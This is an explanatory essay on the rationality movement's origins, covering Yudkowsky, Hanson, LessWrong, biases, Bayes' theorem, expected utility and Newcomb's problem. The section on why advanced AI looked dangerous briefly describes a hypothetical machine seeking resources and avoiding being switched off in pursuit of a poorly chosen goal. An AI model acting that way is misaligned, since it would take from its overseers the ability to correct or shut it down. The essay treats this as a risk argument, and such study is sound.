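# The founding goals of the rationality movement, and their relation to decision theory and AI safety

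## The people, organisations and terms

The rationality movement is a community of people who try to reason and decide better, drawing on probability theory, psychology and extensive written argument. It formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, between 2006 and 2009, and later became most active in the San Francisco Bay Area. Members call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz, who held that reason alone can supply knowledge of the world. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. It also overlaps with AI safety, which is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in this circle focus mostly on harm that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. People in and around the movement disagree about its boundaries.

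### Founders and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and AI researcher born in 1979, wrote the essays that the movement's vocabulary comes from. Robin Hanson, an economist, was the other main writer on the movement's first blog. Anna Salamon is co-founder and president of its training organisation. Scott Alexander was one of LessWrong's most popular writers before he started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. He replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021.

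In 2000, six years before the first blog, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, "the institute" from here on) with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that future AI systems could endanger humanity, and by 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff were working on how to identify and manage that danger. The institute sold its name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a month later.

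Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on human rationality, sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong, a new site he set up as a community blog and forum, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Rationalists call Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009 the Sequences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published more than 300 of them in 2015 as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. From 2010 Yudkowsky also serialised a work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through it.

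In 2012 Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that grew out of the institute and runs rationality workshops. Lightcone Infrastructure, another Berkeley non-profit, dates from 2021. It runs LessWrong and a companion site for technical AI research, as well as Lighthaven, a conference campus.

### How people judge: heuristics and biases

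The founders took their picture of human error from experimental psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use when they estimate chances. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how much it resembles a typical member (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). When they already have a number, they start from it and adjust (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts took little effort and usually worked, but led to systematic, predictable errors. They hoped that understanding these errors would improve people's decisions.

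The best-known example concerns a fictional woman, Linda. She is 31, single, bright and outspoken, and has a degree in philosophy. As a student, she cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear weapons. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave this description to 142 undergraduates and asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any A and B. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

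Representativeness explains this mistake well. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to talk people out of it. When they reworded the shorter option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated it less likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, without mentioning probability, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

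Expertise did not reliably prevent the error. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, made it 85% of the time when the two statements were part of a longer list. Practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom plus a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. But 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error only 36% of the time when they rated the two statements in a more transparent version of the test.

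Other psychologists, including Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, objected that the wording was at fault. In ordinary English, "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, and on that reading the answer is not a mistake. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this online with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one version of the question. Asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, people answered 9.9 on average. The average was 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists", so the effect persisted with the clearer wording. However, the researchers found no conjunction effect when the question was about James, a bohemian dropout who might be an artist, a Republican or both.

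How the question is asked also matters. In *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) cite an error rate of 70% when people put a number on each statement, against 22% in an experiment that asked how many of 100 people fit each one. In their own work, getting adults to think aloud reduced errors about people's characters, but not errors about draws of poker chips with stated odds. The bias is real but less uniform than the 85% figure suggests, and how far people can escape it depends on the task.

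### How an ideal reasoner would judge: Bayes' theorem

Calling the Linda answer a mistake requires a standard for beliefs, and the founders used probability theory. For them, its central result was Bayes' theorem, a formula for how much to change one's mind given new evidence. Yudkowsky taught it with a medical case in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The scan comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

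Counting heads is the easiest way in. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these get a positive scan. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 get a positive scan as well. That makes 1,030 positive scans, of which 80 are real cases, and 80 ÷ 1,030 is 7.8%. The formula does the same sum with proportions:

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ P(positive)

= (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.078

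The vertical bar means "given". The initial 1% is the prior probability, and the 7.8% is the posterior. According to the studies Yudkowsky drew on, only around 15% of doctors get this right, and most estimate between 70% and 80%. They appear to confuse the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. When researchers stated the problem in head counts like those above, 46% of doctors answered correctly.

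Rationalists often use odds to reach the same result more quickly. A positive scan is 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or about 8.3, times as likely if the woman has cancer as if she does not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by that ratio gives new odds of about 1 to 12. The result still depends heavily on the prior. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a woman who tested positive on a test of similar quality would have about an eight in a million chance of having it.

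In the medical case, surveys supply the prior. No such data exist for a question like whether a technology nobody has built will be dangerous, so two people who both follow Bayes' theorem can start from different priors and reach very different conclusions. Tversky and Kahneman made the general point in their 1983 paper that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another. It can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but it can't determine which consistent set is true.

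### How an ideal agent would choose: expected utility

For choices, the corresponding standard came from decision theory, the formal study of which option an agent should pick given its beliefs and preferences. The usual rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, list its possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results:

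EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that will certainly save 10 lives or one that has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, the safe programme scores 1 × 10 = 10 and the gamble scores 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the donor should gamble. If the donor instead regards saving 1,000 lives as only 400 times as good as saving one, the gamble scores 0.02 × 400 = 8, and the donor should choose the safe programme. A lower probability can also reverse the choice. If every life counts equally but the gamble's chance of success is 0.5% rather than 2%, its score falls from 20 to 5.

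Under this rule, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. This is why people who accept the rule pay attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The rule can be applied to any goals, good or bad. Philosophers still dispute what "the probability of the outcome given the act" should mean in unusual cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice in advance.

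### Two kinds of rationality

Each standard corresponds to one meaning of the word "rationality". Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that match the world as closely as the evidence allows. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best achieve one's goals, whatever they are. *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012) notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists used both terms before the movement's founders did, while economists often used "rational" to mean self-interested and film-makers used it to mean unfeeling. Yudkowsky rejected the film-makers' meaning, holding that emotions, hunches and wordless intuitions can be more or less rational, just as spoken arguments can.

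He gave his definitions on 16 March 2009, according to *Seq Rerun What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, part of a later group rereading of the Sequences. He conceded that nobody can carry out the full mathematics for most real problems, so people would have to learn their own flaws and find workable habits. That was why he built a whole site instead of posting the axioms on a single page.

The two kinds of rationality usually support each other, since false beliefs tend to make it harder for people to achieve their goals. They can also conflict. A patient who believes in a sugar pill may feel less pain, and she could lose that relief if she learned the truth about the pill. Readers of the Sequences disagreed about which kind is the main goal. In the comments on the rerun of the 2009 definitions, one commenter held that accurate beliefs are worth having only because they help a person act.

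### Why advanced AI looked dangerous

Around 2000, a small number of people thought that highly capable AI might be a threat, but most scientists in the field paid the idea little attention. The argument was that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength, so a machine that planned and invented better than humans could gain a similar advantage over them. The mathematician I. J. Good had given a reason to expect this to happen fast. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that was better at it than humans could design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion.

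That process does not ensure that the machine's goals are good. An agent can maximise expected utility for any list of values, and human values are hard to write down completely. A machine with a badly chosen goal could do harm without being hostile, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, and people may be in the way of both. If the machine were also more capable than its makers, they might not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky's early term for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity was "Friendly AI". He wanted designers to build in such goals from the start.

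Critics disputed the step about speed, arguing that some problems may have hard limits on how efficiently any program can solve them. If designing better minds is one of them, the intelligence explosion may never happen. This objection does not refute the point about goals, though a slower process would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Three accounts of the purpose

The founders therefore had research on errors in reasoning, a mathematical ideal to measure those errors against, and a worry about AI. There are three possible accounts of what they meant to do with the research and the ideal, given that worry.

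There are three views of what the rationality movement was founded to do. The first is that it was meant to study good thinking. The essays and workshops would then be attempts to develop a craft that anyone could use for any end, and the movement would succeed if people reasoned better than before. The second is that it was meant to build a lasting community whose members hold each other to higher standards of argument and get things done together. On this view, the meetups and shared houses are part of the goal. The third is that it was meant to reduce the danger from AI. The Singularity Institute existed before the blogs, and teaching people to reason would be a way to find and prepare those who could help it reduce that danger.

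One person can hold all three goals, and much of the time they support the same activities. They conflict over practical decisions, such as whether a workshop should admit anyone who wants to think more clearly or choose the applicants most likely to work on AI.

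## Why an AI institute set out to create rationalists

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute to build an AI. Nine years later he was writing about how to think on LessWrong, a new website that asked its members not to mention AI. *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which he posted there in March 2009, explains the connection. He wrote that many causes gain when rationality spreads, because people need slightly more of it than usual to see the case for them, even as sympathetic bystanders. He considered the institute an extreme example. After "years of bogging down", he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists".

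"Recursed" is programmers' language. A procedure recurses when it pauses a task, runs itself on a smaller task whose answer it needs, and then goes back to the first one. Yudkowsky meant that he had put off the work on AI to do something it depended on. (The version of the essay in the 2015 book uses the institute's later name.)

### The steps of the argument

The essay covers all this in two sentences. Yudkowsky's other essays from 2008 and 2009 fill in the rest, and the argument comes out roughly like this:

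1. The case that advanced AI is dangerous is hard to judge, because it concerns machines that nobody has built.
2. Many people who hear the case reject or distort it, and they do so through ordinary errors of reasoning.
3. Writing can teach people to make fewer of those errors.
4. Some of the people who learn will then see the case for themselves, and some of those will help.

In *Something to Protect* (2008), he gave a reason for expecting the last step. He thought that people who go looking for a good cause tend to pick a cliché, but that people who "learn how to multiply", by which he meant working out expected utility, may recognise an important cause when they meet one. His example was a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The gamble saves 450 people on average, yet many readers prefer the certainty. He then asked them to imagine that one of the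 500 is their daughter, but they don't know which one. Her chance of living is 80% under the certain option and 90% under the gamble.

A reader who accepts this calculation accepts the kind of reasoning that makes a modest chance of human extinction look urgent, but she can still hold any view about how likely AI is to cause it.

### The first plan: build it quickly

Yudkowsky came to believe that ordinary errors mislead people about AI largely because of his own history. In December 1996, aged 17, he wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity-worship*, that superintelligent machines would be ethical and would not kill people. He argued that the machines would know if human lives had objective meaning, and said that if lives had none, he did not care whether the machines ground people up for spare atoms.

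By 1997 he had turned this into an argument from expected utility, which he reconstructed with some embarrassment in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either life has meaning or it does not. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot favour one option over another. With p as the probability that life has meaning, and V as the value of each option if it does:

EU(build) − EU(don't build) = p × (V(build) − V(don't build)) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0)

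The last term vanishes, so he ignored it and considered only the worlds in which life has a meaning. Humans had argued for thousands of years about what that meaning is without settling the question, so he concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find out, and that building one was the right thing to do.

The algebra is correct, but the part he kept has a problem. He assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it, and that its "should" would match the human one. His argument therefore left out the possibility that a machine with some other goal could do terrible harm in a world where life has meaning. He also never defined "intelligence" or "meaning", because he thought he had shown that he didn't need to.

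Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) described how to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He proposed to do this with a "seed AI", a program that would keep improving itself until it could decide what to do next. He founded the institute in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission on US tax forms until 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly.

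Yudkowsky was already treating benevolence as a design problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which complicates the usual story that the institute first wanted to build AI and later discovered the danger. By his later account, he had no real sense at the time that he might fail to design a benevolent AI.

### The change of mind

He gained that sense in late 2002, according to his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that carrying them out would have led to disaster. He had thought of the future as indestructible, much as teenagers think of themselves. He decided to stop designing an AI until he understood the problem, although admitting "I'm not ready to write code" lowered his standing among people who wanted to build one. He dated the start of his training as a rationalist to that moment.

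He attributed his old mistake to being good at refuting other people but lenient with himself. He had asked whether he was allowed to believe ideas he liked and whether he was forced to believe ideas he disliked. At the time he had not heard of Kahneman. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) he described finding a web page that mentioned some of the experiments on biases. He was so surprised that he emailed its author to ask whether one of them was real. The author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, and an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, later bought him the standard collection of research on the subject.

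The other influence was *Probability Theory*, a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem in several legitimate ways, get the same answer each time, and then find the faulty step in other people's different answers. Yudkowsky decided that his AI designs had to meet that standard. None of them did, so he discarded them and took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend both to a mind that could reason about and change itself.

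This account comes from Yudkowsky's recollections, written about six years later. He said that his memory for events was poor, and he could not recall whether he read Jaynes before or after the turning point. An index of these essays on LessWrong dates the final step to 2003. The 1996 post confirms where he started, but his own account is most of the evidence for the order and causes of what followed.

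Yudkowsky called his posts on Overcoming Bias the letter he wished he could have written to his younger self. If he had been clever and well-meaning but still badly wrong about AI, because of errors psychologists had already described, other people were probably making the same errors, and someone could warn them.

Yudkowsky had also tried persuading AI builders one at a time. One, who had hoped to evolve an AI by rewarding the right behaviour, changed his mind and lamented that he had nearly destroyed the world. Others said they did not know that their plans would fail, which Yudkowsky compared to asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. Some said that if they slowed down for safety, careless rivals would beat them. Yudkowsky suspected that they vividly imagined losing the race but not killing everyone, though he conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are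 thinking.

The reply about rivals isn't clearly a bias. In the comments on the same essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be the first to build one. Another commenter answered that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Two careful people could disagree about this question of timing and strategy without either making the kind of mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described.

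### Hanson's reasons for Overcoming Bias

Hanson came to the subject differently. Marginal Revolution's *Report on Transhumanism* (2004) describes a conference talk in which he argued that perfectly rational beings could not "agree to disagree", and that people today disagree largely because they deceive themselves about what they know. When he opened the blog Overcoming Bias, he proposed that people spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on becoming less biased in general. His list of subjects included self-deception, statistical tools and social institutions that might discourage bias, but not AI.

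In a 2007 talk, Hanson went further and said that overcoming bias should come before any other cause. As the economics site Econlib (2007) summarised his reasoning, other people disagree with you about any cause you have, at least about how important it is, and they are right more often than you think. You may well be wrong, so you should try to reduce the chance of that before committing yourself.

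Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist, did not accept this, and neither did the Econlib post. Hanson replied in the comments that their resistance would make sense if biases in choosing causes were small, but would be harder to defend if they were large. One reader objected that if only reasonable people drop their causes to work on their biases, the unreasonable ones keep campaigning. The reader added that people often back different causes because they care about different things, such as liberty or security, and that removing factual errors would not settle those disagreements. Hanson's argument also applies to his own cause, since many people disagree that overcoming bias should come first.

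Hanson's reasoning starts from not knowing which cause is right, so the first of the three accounts of the movement's purpose, the study of good thinking, fits him well. Yudkowsky already had a cause, and he says that the danger from AI came first. The two men could share a blog because the same essays served both purposes.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a single system might race ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and spread across many projects.

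### Sharing the rationalists

The rest of *Common Interest of Many Causes* is about what the institute should do with the people it trained. Yudkowsky expected many of them not to take up his project, and said that was fine. Atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana also needed an audience that could face an uncomfortable fact. If each group taught some general reasoning and pointed its supporters to the same shared material, each would lose some of the people it had trained and gain some trained by others. In return, each group's members would have to be able to "temporarily shut up" about their own cause, even if they thought it was the best one.

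If five groups train 100 people each, and the trainees spread evenly over the five causes, every cause ends up with 100 supporters, as many as if each group had kept its own. The gain from the bargain has to come from the effort saved by sharing materials, from people finding causes that suit them better, or from people helping more than one cause. A group could also gain by cheating. If it kept its own 100 trainees while collecting 20 from each of the other four groups, it would have 180 supporters, and the others would drop to 80 each. Yudkowsky saw this problem and suggested that the shared resources stop listing any group that refused to mention the others.

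Yudkowsky also argued that ranking causes could backfire. The president of an unnamed organisation had told him that its message, "This is the best thing you can do", had brought in little, while the X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, did very well with "Here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky thought that most potential donors already wish they did more good, and that telling them one cause beats all others starts arguments and adds little motivation. A dollar given to one cause can't go to another, but he said that people keep separate mental budgets, so hearing about a second cause may increase their total giving. This was a guess about donors' psychology, and he cited no figures. He did allow for separate forums where people could debate which cause deserved the most.

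The essay ends by proposing that supporters of these scattered projects also think of themselves as rationalists, which would make it easier to find ten of them in any given city. Hanson was warier of such groups, and warned against taking pleasure in beliefs that one shares with friends but not with most people. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, asked why Hanson then held meet-ups for readers of Overcoming Bias, and argued that a group can use social pressure to reduce bias as well as reinforce it. Members of Caplan's own lunch group are expected to bet on their claims or change their minds.

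### A site that did not discuss AI

The original LessWrong's About page describes the site as "devoted to refining the art of human rationality - the art of thinking". It mentions experiments on bias, probability theory and decision theory, and says that people should apply them in daily life and public debate. It says the site is brought to readers by the Future of Humanity Institute. It does not mention the Singularity Institute or any danger from AI.

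In the site's first weeks, the page also asked members not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a human) until the end of April 2009. The stated reason was to keep discussion from drifting while the community was being established. LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* records that members jokingly called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The rule was awkward in practice because it covered examples from AI even when they were relevant to a point about reasoning.

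The ban can be read as protecting a project about reasoning in general. Yudkowsky had written about AI on Overcoming Bias for much of late 2008, and many of his readers would have followed him to the new site to keep arguing about it. People who had come to learn about reasoning might then have left. On this reading, he was keeping his side of the bargain with other causes, and the ban applied to his supporters as much as to his critics.

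Alternatively, Yudkowsky may only have been deferring the real subject. The ban lasted about two months, and teaching reasoning first and bringing in AI later was part of the founding argument. He had done something similar in January 2008, when he argued in *Something to Protect* that rationality grows out of caring about something more important, and that it is right to use rationality to serve such a cause, but did not name his own. When a reader asked where he had anything at stake, he replied in the comments that naming it would have turned the essay into "overt propaganda", and told the reader to look at his website. Another reader already suspected that the essays would end up as a way to attract libertarians and people who wanted to live for centuries, and to label everyone else irrational.

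The two readings are compatible, and *Common Interest of Many Causes* supports both. Yudkowsky posted the essay while the ban was in force, and in it he called the benefit to many causes a "not-so-hidden agenda". His personal site also presented his work on rationality and AI side by side. So there is only weak evidence of concealment, but strong evidence that the institute hoped to benefit. By 2011, a Singularity Institute strategic plan listed LessWrong and the wider community as a resource to cultivate and a place to recruit supporters.

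Readers did not always get a consistent answer about the plan, though. In the 2008 comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader guessed that Yudkowsky was using the blog to enhance human intelligence, as a safer route than AI. Another said he had suggested much the same six weeks earlier and Yudkowsky had denied it.

### Would better reasoners agree?

The founding argument assumes that errors in reasoning mostly make people underrate the case about AI. Some errors do have this effect. For example, people who judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples will underrate one with no precedent. Other errors make people overrate the case. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more likely than it is, and the case about AI is a story with several parts. Suppose it needs five things to be true, and a reader gives each of them an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold.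 The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Training might therefore lower her estimate. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be an excellent reason to help the institute, but at 30% for each step the total is 0.2%, and the reason to help then depends heavily on whether anyone can reduce the danger.

Hanson is a difficult case for the argument. He knew the research on bias and wrote alongside Yudkowsky for two years, but was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve itself. One of them may have been making an error, but their shared training did not show which. They could also have started from different priors.

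Yudkowsky also believed the conclusion before he wrote the lessons, worked for an institute that depended on donations, and chose the examples. Readers who learned Bayes' theorem from him had a reason to trust him on other subjects too. The theorem gives a way to calculate how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Nobody in 2009 had measured the numbers this requires, but suppose that 60% of trained readers would come to accept the danger if it were real, and 20% if it were not. A reader's acceptance is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should multiply the odds that the danger is real by three. If the teaching would persuade 60% of readers either way, the ratio is one and their agreement is not evidence.

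Readers could have protected themselves by checking the argument about AI directly, if someone had written it out. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the institute's position. He wrote that anyone who wanted one had to construct it, despite the community's intense interest in rationalism. The pieces were in Yudkowsky's essays, but readers who have to assemble an argument from hundreds of posts will find it hard to say which premise they reject.

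*Something to Protect* offers another safeguard, arguing that people who want badly enough to succeed will drop methods that don't work, even ones they are proud of. That is plausible for a trader or an engineer, who soon learns whether a method works. When a reader asked whether Yudkowsky got such feedback daily, he said he probably wouldn't know whether he had succeeded for at least another ten years. As Yudkowsky argued, caring a great deal about the outcome can make a person more willing to look foolish, but that person still needs feedback to discover that he is wrong.

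Yudkowsky's own past is good evidence that an intelligent person can go badly wrong about AI and later notice. But in 1997 he had also weighed outcomes by their probabilities, and he concluded that he should build a superintelligence as fast as he could. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked how much, in Bayesian terms, those failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. That was a fair question for his students too. To answer it without assuming the conclusion, someone would have had to test their reasoning on questions with known answers before asking them about AI.

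## Rationality defined as winning, with Newcomb's problem as the test

Yudkowsky proposed judging a way of reasoning by whether people who use it end up with more of what they want than people who don't. He defended this test with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about money in boxes. Most specialists thought the rational choice in this puzzle is the one that leaves people poorer, and Yudkowsky thought they had the wrong idea of "rational". His answer gave the movement its working definition of the word and the slogan "rationalists should win".

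### The puzzle

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky describes Omega, a visitor from another galaxy that predicts people's choices and has been right all 100 times so far. Omega sets a transparent box and an opaque box in front of someone and flies off. The person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

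The puzzle is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Nozick had tried it on friends and students. According to a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

Both answers can come from maximising expected utility. They differ in how they fill in the probability of an outcome given an act. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent asks how likely each outcome would be if she learned that she had chosen the act. Suppose Omega is right with probability p whatever she chooses, and she values only the money. Then:

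EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

EU(two boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

In a 2009 retelling, Yudkowsky made Omega right 99 times out of 100. At that accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If p is the probability that Omega predicts correctly, the two values are equal when 1,000,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which gives p = 0.5005. An evidential decision theorist would therefore take only one box even if Omega did only slightly better than a coin toss.

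In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks what each act would bring about. Omega has already left, so nothing she does now can fill or empty the opaque box. If q is the probability that the million is already there, the same q belongs in both sums:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q, so she doesn't need to know q. This is an argument from dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one.

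*Newcomb's problem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, supports the causal side with a medical example. People with a disfiguring disease almost always lose weight. Someone who fears he has it might reason that people who gain weight rarely have the disease, so he should eat as much as he can. But weight loss is a symptom, so overeating would not cure him. Causal decision theorists think that someone who leaves the $1,000 behind makes the same mistake, because her choice is a sign of what Omega did earlier, not a cause of it. The notes add that if choices could affect the past and fill the box, everyone should take one box.

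### Why Yudkowsky judged by the money

Yudkowsky thought philosophers were wrong to start with an idea of a reasonable decision and then explain away the fact that people who decided that way left with only $1,000. He wanted to start with the people who left with the most money, work out what they had in common, and call that reasonable. He wrote that "Rational agents should WIN", and by winning he meant getting whatever one values, which could include other people's happiness or the state of the world in a million years.

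Causal decision theorists answered that Omega rewards irrational people, and a rational person can't help that. Yudkowsky replied that this complaint would be fair against some imaginary beings, such as one that pays only people born with a certain gene, or one that pays only people who choose an option because it comes last alphabetically in English. It doesn't apply to Omega, which pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision.

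Yudkowsky then took up a dialogue by James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses. But she says she wants Irene's options and still doesn't approve of Irene's choice, since anyone in either woman's position gets $1,000 more by taking the money. Yudkowsky answered that Rachel has nothing to envy except Irene's choice, which she could simply have made herself. He concluded that people should not claim to be more rational than someone they envy only for her decisions.

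The disagreement depends on what it means to be able to make Irene's choice. When Rachel decides, her opaque box is almost certainly empty, so if she changed her mind at the last second, she would most likely get nothing. In Joyce's view, she never had Irene's opportunity. Yudkowsky judged the method of deciding that Omega had predicted, and a person who decides as Irene does almost always finds the million.

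Yudkowsky also described a version with higher stakes, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works. If the predictor, Omega, is right 99% of the time, people who take one box save the Earth in 99% of cases, and people who take both save it in about 11%. Yudkowsky asked whether readers in that position would wish that taking one box were the reasonable decision, and suggested that those who would should change their definition of "reasonable". A causal decision theorist can answer that taking both boxes still gives the Earth a slightly better chance, whatever Omega has already done.

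Yudkowsky's interest in the puzzle came partly from AI. Causal decision theorists agree that a person who can bind herself to take one box before Omega makes its prediction should do so, because this causes Omega to fill the box. An AI that can rewrite its own code could easily bind itself, so one built to take both boxes would turn itself into a one-boxer if it expected to meet Omega. Yudkowsky said he had worked out a general theory for such cases, the first in a line that later led to functional decision theory, but that writing it up would take a small book. He conceded that without the write-up he had not refuted causal decision theory.

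He applied the same test to his own methods. If Bayesian reasoning ever led to decisions that earned systematically less than those of some alternative, he wrote, then "Bayes has to go out the window". He treated probability theory as his current best guess about how to win.

### Winning on average

Many of Yudkowsky's readers objected that winning is an outcome, while rationality is a property of choices. An agent can act only on what she knows, so she may do everything right and still lose. One reader described a bet on two dice that pays $100 if they add up to less than 5 and costs $10 if they add up to more than 5. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, 6 win and 26 lose, so the bet is worth (6 × 100 − 26 × 10) ÷ 36, or about $9.44, on average. A sensible person takes it, although she will lose 72% of the time. Someone who has peeked and seen that one die shows a six knows that the bet will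 lose, and should refuse it.

Some readers proposed saying that rationalists maximise *expected* utility. Others objected that an agent who aimed only at a high expectation could reach it by ignoring bad news or by persuading herself that her lottery ticket will win. A real agent wants the money itself, and careful expectations are her means of getting it. Someone whose plans keep failing could also insist that they looked excellent beforehand, an excuse Yudkowsky wanted to rule out.

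In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using the slogan "Rationalists should win", because people seemed to think he was promising that anyone who called herself a rationalist would become invincible. He had meant it as a warning against losing repeatedly and taking comfort in having been reasonable. If people one considers irrational do better "on a systematic and predictable basis", he argued, it is time to reconsider what is rational. One replacement he suggested was "Rationality is systematized winning".

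The word "systematized" addresses the objection that a rational bet can lose on a roll of the dice. Losing one bet is not evidence that taking it was a mistake, but a person who loses money over a thousand such bets has probably miscalculated the odds. In 2023 Yudkowsky restated the idea more cautiously, saying that how much someone is winning is a check on how rational she can claim to have been.

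Another objection applies even after the change of wording. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver whom others believe to be crazy has an advantage. A rational driver might therefore systematically and predictably lose to a reckless one. Yudkowsky's rule about envy only partly answers this objection. If the reckless driver's reputation came from his past choices, the rational driver could have made the same choices. But if it came from his face or his family, she envies something she could not have chosen, and her losses don't count against her reasoning.

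### An academic version of the standard

Some philosophers had already tried to tie rationality more closely to success, and Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gave their approach a general justification. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. An experiment measures the effect of one thing by changing it and holding everything else constant, and in Newcomb's problem there are two things to change.

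If the experimenter changes only the act, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she changes people's decision theory, the prediction changes with it, and people whose theory leads them to take one box usually get the million. Greene thinks both experiments give correct results. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which of them measures rationality. He favours testing theories because he thinks it would be odd for more rational people to do worse than others with equal abilities, beliefs and luck.

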